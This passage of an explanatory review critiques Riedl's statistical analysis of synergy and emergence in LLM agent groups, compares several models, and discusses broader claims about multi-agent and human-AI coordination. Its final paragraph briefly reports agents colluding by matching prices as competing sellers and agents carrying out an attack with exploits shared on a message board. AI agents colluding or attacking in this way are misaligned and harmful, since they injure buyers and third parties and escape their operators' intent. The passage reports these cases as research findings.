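A game ends as soon as the group wins, so groups that do badly play longer and have more time to develop patterns. This makes it difficult to link synergy to success, because synergy can appear to be associated with failure. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds of every game.

About 23 percent of the groups won before the tenth round and so had no ten-round score. The share was similar in each condition, at 22 percent in Plain, 25 percent in Persona and 20 percent in ToM. Leaving these groups out would bias the sample toward slower ones, so Riedl gave more weight to the remaining groups whose games looked likely to end early. He estimated that likelihood from the target's distance from the midpoint and its remainder when divided by the number of agents.

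The weights can correct for differences in how easy the targets are, but not for differences in how well groups coordinate. Suppose two groups face equally difficult targets, and one wins in round six because its members work well together. That group drops out of the analysis, and a group still playing in round ten takes its place. If synergy helps groups win quickly, the analysis loses some of the best evidence of synergy.

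Riedl then fitted a regression that predicts success from synergy, redundancy and their product, controlling for the prompt and the target's difficulty. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but their product did, with a coefficient of 0.24 (p = 0.014). Each added unit of redundancy therefore multiplies the odds ratio for a unit of synergy by about 1.27 (e^0.24). Riedl interprets this as a sign that groups do best when their members share a goal and contribute different information.

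A positive coefficient on a product can have other meanings. The corrected scores can be negative, and two negative numbers also have a positive product, so the model predicts the same boost for groups that score below the null on both. The two scores are also hard to separate. For two unrelated agents with equally strong habits, the MMI definition that Riedl used here gives exactly as much synergy as redundancy. Before the correction for shuffled data, their product is then the square of one number, which measures how much each agent's next guess depends on its last. If steadier agents win more often, the same interaction could appear without any complementary roles.

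Riedl also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. He estimated that the ToM prompt, by increasing synergy, raised the chance of winning by 3.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 0 to 7 points, p = 0.053). He calls this result marginal in the main text but "significant" in the appendix. It is compatible with the lack of a detectable difference in success rates, because the experiment was too small to detect such a small effect directly.

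The estimate is causal only if nothing else influences both a group's synergy and its chance of winning. Riedl randomized the prompts but could not randomize synergy. An agent's tendency to stay near its previous guess is one plausible influence on both, since it raises measured synergy and may stop the group from overcorrecting. Riedl lists establishing a more direct link between synergy and performance as future work.

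## Other models and the wider claims

### Success with four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, again in groups of ten at a temperature of 1. Two are versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The others are Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table shows the share of groups that won.

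| Model | Plain | Persona | ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Persona groups won more often than Plain groups with every model. With 100 groups per condition, a test of equal proportions gives p-values of about 0.006 for the gain with Qwen3 and 0.03 for Gemini. The smaller gains with the two Llama models could be due to chance.

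Adding the ToM request to the personas did not clearly help any model. ToM groups won less often than Persona groups with three of the four models, and only two points more often with Llama 70B. The drops with Gemini (4 points) and Qwen3 (13 points) are small enough to be chance, but Llama 8B did clearly worse with the request.

In the 2025 version of the study, which had 200 Llama 8B groups per condition, Riedl reported that ToM groups did significantly worse than Plain groups (p = 0.007). But the win rates correspond to 21 wins for Plain and 11 for ToM, which gives a p-value of about 0.10. The reported value matches a comparison of the ToM groups with the Persona groups, which had 28 wins. The ToM request therefore seems to have made agents that already had personas perform worse, but the evidence that ToM groups did worse than Plain groups is weak.

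### Different agents that still fail

Llama 8B groups failed even though their members differed from one another. Differences between agents were significant in the mixed models for 86 percent of Plain groups, 92 percent of Persona groups and 80 percent of ToM groups. Gemini's Plain groups won far more often, although only 64 percent of them showed significant differences. Most Llama 8B groups kept overcorrecting, alternating between guesses that were too high and too low. Some agents may have guessed consistently higher than others, but the whole group still swung back and forth.

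These swings made the losing groups predictable. In the 2025 version, 15.8 percent of Llama 8B groups had a significant I3, compared with 2 percent of GPT-4.1 groups. Losing games last longer, which may explain part of this gap, but the result still confirms that a high I3 can accompany failure.

Riedl suggests that Llama 8B is too weak at reasoning about others. But its groups also usually lost in the Plain condition, where the prompt did not ask for such reasoning, so the model may simply have been bad at the game.

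With the other three models, the share of differentiated groups rose from Plain to Persona and again to ToM, as it had with GPT-4.1. For Gemini, the shares were 64, 77 and 86 percent. This is the most consistent effect of the prompts across models, although the increase from Persona to ToM did not bring a clear gain in wins.

### Which emergence tests failed

The next table lists the conditions in which each model's groups scored significantly above zero on Riedl's two tests of emergence.

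| Model | Emergence capacity | Practical criterion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Persona | Plain | None |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Persona | All three | Persona |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Plain, ToM | Persona, ToM | ToM |
| Qwen3 235B | All three | Persona, ToM | Persona, ToM |

GPT-4.1 passed both tests in the Plain and Persona conditions, so no prompt led every model to pass both tests. Some failures were narrow. For example, Qwen3 missed the practical criterion in the Plain condition with p = 0.052.

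The combined p-values from Fisher's method add to the uncertainty. On the practical criterion, Gemini's combined p-value was 0.662, even though its Persona and ToM groups passed the Wilcoxon test with p-values below 0.0001. A small shift across many groups, like the one with GPT-4.1, could produce this mismatch. Llama 8B's combined p-value on the same criterion was 1.000.

For I3 and G3, Riedl reports one result per model, combined across prompts. Qwen3 had no significant I3, and Llama 8B had no significant G3. The combined results don't show whether the ToM request also made groups of the other models more predictable, which was its clearest effect on GPT-4.1.

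### How Qwen3 got stuck

Qwen3 agents often repeated the same reasoning without settling on a guess. In one typical loop, an agent has learned that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, the same apparent contradiction as with 5 and 6 in Riedl's example. It rereads the instructions, finds the same two facts and starts again. Raising one guess by 1 could not have carried the sum past the target unless someone else had also changed their guess, so the agent could have worked out that somebody had.

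In other cases, the agent considered that the others might have changed their guesses but could not know how. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity." In his account, the agents often recognized that the group was oscillating, but they kept looking for certainty that the game could not provide. Sampling at a temperature of 1, which adds randomness, did not break the loops.

Riedl reduced the problem by adding a line to Qwen3's prompt that told the agent to repeat its last guess if it was re-evaluating more than once. However, this makes Qwen3's emergence results harder to interpret, because the added instruction may have produced some of them. A strong habit of repeating guesses can register as synergy in the emergence capacity measure and as a lasting role in the mixed models. Qwen3 had the strongest results of the four models on both. Its p-values for emergence capacity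 were below 10⁻⁹ in every condition, and between 89 and 97 percent of its groups were differentiated.

All five models in the study date from 2024 or 2025. The large gap between the two Llama models suggests that the results depend heavily on a model's ability, so they may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Riedl's advice to developers

Riedl concludes that developers should design how agents relate to one another as well as improve each agent's ability. In his view, an effective group needs a shared objective and members whose contributions complement one another, and prompts can encourage both.

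His results support this only in part. Switching from Llama 8B to Llama 70B raised the success rate of Plain groups by about 42 percentage points, while the largest gain from any prompt was 20 points, so individual ability mattered more over this range. Among the prompts, the evidence is stronger for giving agents different personas than for asking them to think about one another.

Riedl also warns against treating synergy as evidence of sophisticated cognition or consciousness. Synergy describes how the parts of a system relate to the whole, and it can arise in very simple systems. His examples include agents that learn by trial and error and contagion spreading through a population.

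### A general criterion for emergence

In their October 2026 paper, Riedl and Rosas argue that AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for too many different things. The words can refer to interactions between components inside a model, to a group of agents outperforming its members, or to people doing better with AI than without it. They propose calling a system's behavior emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

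In the guessing game, the group's error is clearly such an outcome, so the practical criterion fits this definition. Emergence capacity fits less well because it measures how two agents' guesses predict their own next guesses, which may have little to do with winning.

"Only if" makes synergy a necessary condition for emergence, but elsewhere in the paper Riedl and Rosas treat positive synergy as sufficient. By that standard, two coins would be an emergent system whenever someone had a use for their exclusive-or, which is whether they landed on different sides.

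Riedl and Rosas also rank evidence on a ladder. Researchers first detect synergy, then locate it, identify its causes, control it and finally make predictions. They place the guessing-game study on every rung, but the support is uneven:

- **Location.** They describe the synergy as being in "agent pairs, not triplets." But the pair measure and G3 have different targets, so a G3 near zero doesn't show that pairs have synergy about the group's error.
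- **Cause.** The random assignment of prompts is good evidence that the wording changed the groups' behavior.
- **Control.** They cite the ToM prompt as a way to control the group. With GPT-4.1, its clearest effects were on predictability and on differences between agents, and neither is synergy.
- **Prediction.** This rung contains a conjecture that still needs testing.

### Objections to the criterion

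One objection is that simpler measures, such as mutual information, would suffice and need less data and computation. Riedl and Rosas agree that researchers can keep using these measures, but argue that interpreting the results requires distinguishing redundancy from synergy. They give a similar answer about O-information, which expresses the balance between the two as a single number. It works for larger systems, but a shift toward synergy could mean either more synergy or less redundancy.

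Other researchers study groups as networks in which several parts interact at once. Riedl and Rosas consider this complementary to their approach, because a network describes which parts interact but not what kind of information those parts carry about an outcome. They also respond to the worry that models, agent groups and human-AI teams are too different to share one theory. They accept that the mechanisms differ but say the theory should be judged by whether its predictions succeed.

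The choice of measure is a harder problem, because the answer can depend on it. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that redundancy has several competing definitions and that none is best for every purpose. Two unrelated agents with steady habits have synergy under MMI but none under BROJA, so they would pass the test for emergence with the first definition and fail it with the second. The criterion can be falsified only if researchers commit to a suitable measure before they see the results.

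### People working with AI

One of the paper's main examples comes from Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025), a study of 667 people solving reasoning tasks with and without AI. They report that help from GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and help from Llama 3.1 8B by 23. Llama, which did very badly in groups of its own copies, helped people nearly as much as the much stronger GPT-4o. People's ability to work with AI was also distinct from their ability to solve problems alone. Those who were better at inferring what others think and know did better with AI, but not without it.

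Riedl and Rosas point out that people improved with the AI's help even on questions it could not solve by itself. This is stronger evidence of synergy than merely outperforming people working alone, which could happen if the AI simply supplied the answers.

But their definition of synergy is broad enough to include cases in which the AI prompts someone to recall a fact they already knew. By that standard, a dictionary that reminds a reader of something they knew would also have synergy with that reader.

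### The theory-of-mind conjecture

Riedl and Rosas conjecture that theory of mind moves models, agent groups and human-AI teams toward synergy. They argue that in each case, one part of the system gains access to another's internal state, which lets the two produce information jointly.

The term "theory of mind" covers three different things in this evidence. In the work on model internals, it refers to how a model's components respond to stories in which characters hold different beliefs. In the guessing game, it is a request in a prompt, and in the human study it is a skill that people have to varying degrees. The researchers did not manipulate that skill, so something related to it, such as general verbal ability, might explain why some people worked better with AI.

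A shift toward synergy in agent groups also conflicts with the ICLR paper, where Riedl describes the stable state of the ToM groups as redundant. Results from the other models don't resolve this conflict. Under the ToM prompt, Gemini and Qwen3 passed both emergence tests, but neither Llama model did.

Riedl and Rosas propose testing the conjecture by giving a model texts that require different amounts of reasoning about beliefs, then measuring whether synergy rises among the components that already have the most of it. That would test only the claim about models. To test the claim about groups, researchers would need to compare synergy with redundancy under each prompt, using a measure that gives unrelated agents a score of zero.

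### Agreement and division of labor in larger groups

ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, published in 2026, in which agents repeatedly chose between two meaningless options after seeing everyone else's choices. Most models tended to follow the majority, although the agents were neither asked to agree nor rewarded for it. Groups could be expected to reach consensus with up to about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached it in a group of 1,000. The agents showed alignment but not complementarity, since they had no work to divide.

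A group may agree on an option that its members did not initially prefer. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that met in pairs and earned points for choosing the same word. GPT-4o had no initial preference between one pair of words, yet groups of three settled on the same word in 60 percent of runs, and groups of 1,000 did so every time. With another pair of words, individual Llama agents favored one, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

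Combining different contributions is harder. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favored the wrong one, and only individual agents knew the decisive facts. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In another experiment, groups of agents built a computer game together, and assigning them roles or a chief executive made little difference. Telling agents to divide the work therefore doesn't ensure they will do it well.

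Successful coordination can also be harmful. Anthropic found that agents acting as competing sellers matched one another's prices to the penny, even after the researchers removed every direct way to communicate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that carried out an attack using exploits others had shared on a message board. Riedl's measures would not distinguish such groups from useful ones. If the macro signal were a cartel's price, the formulas would measure how well the sellers' behavior predicted that price, but not the harm to buyers.
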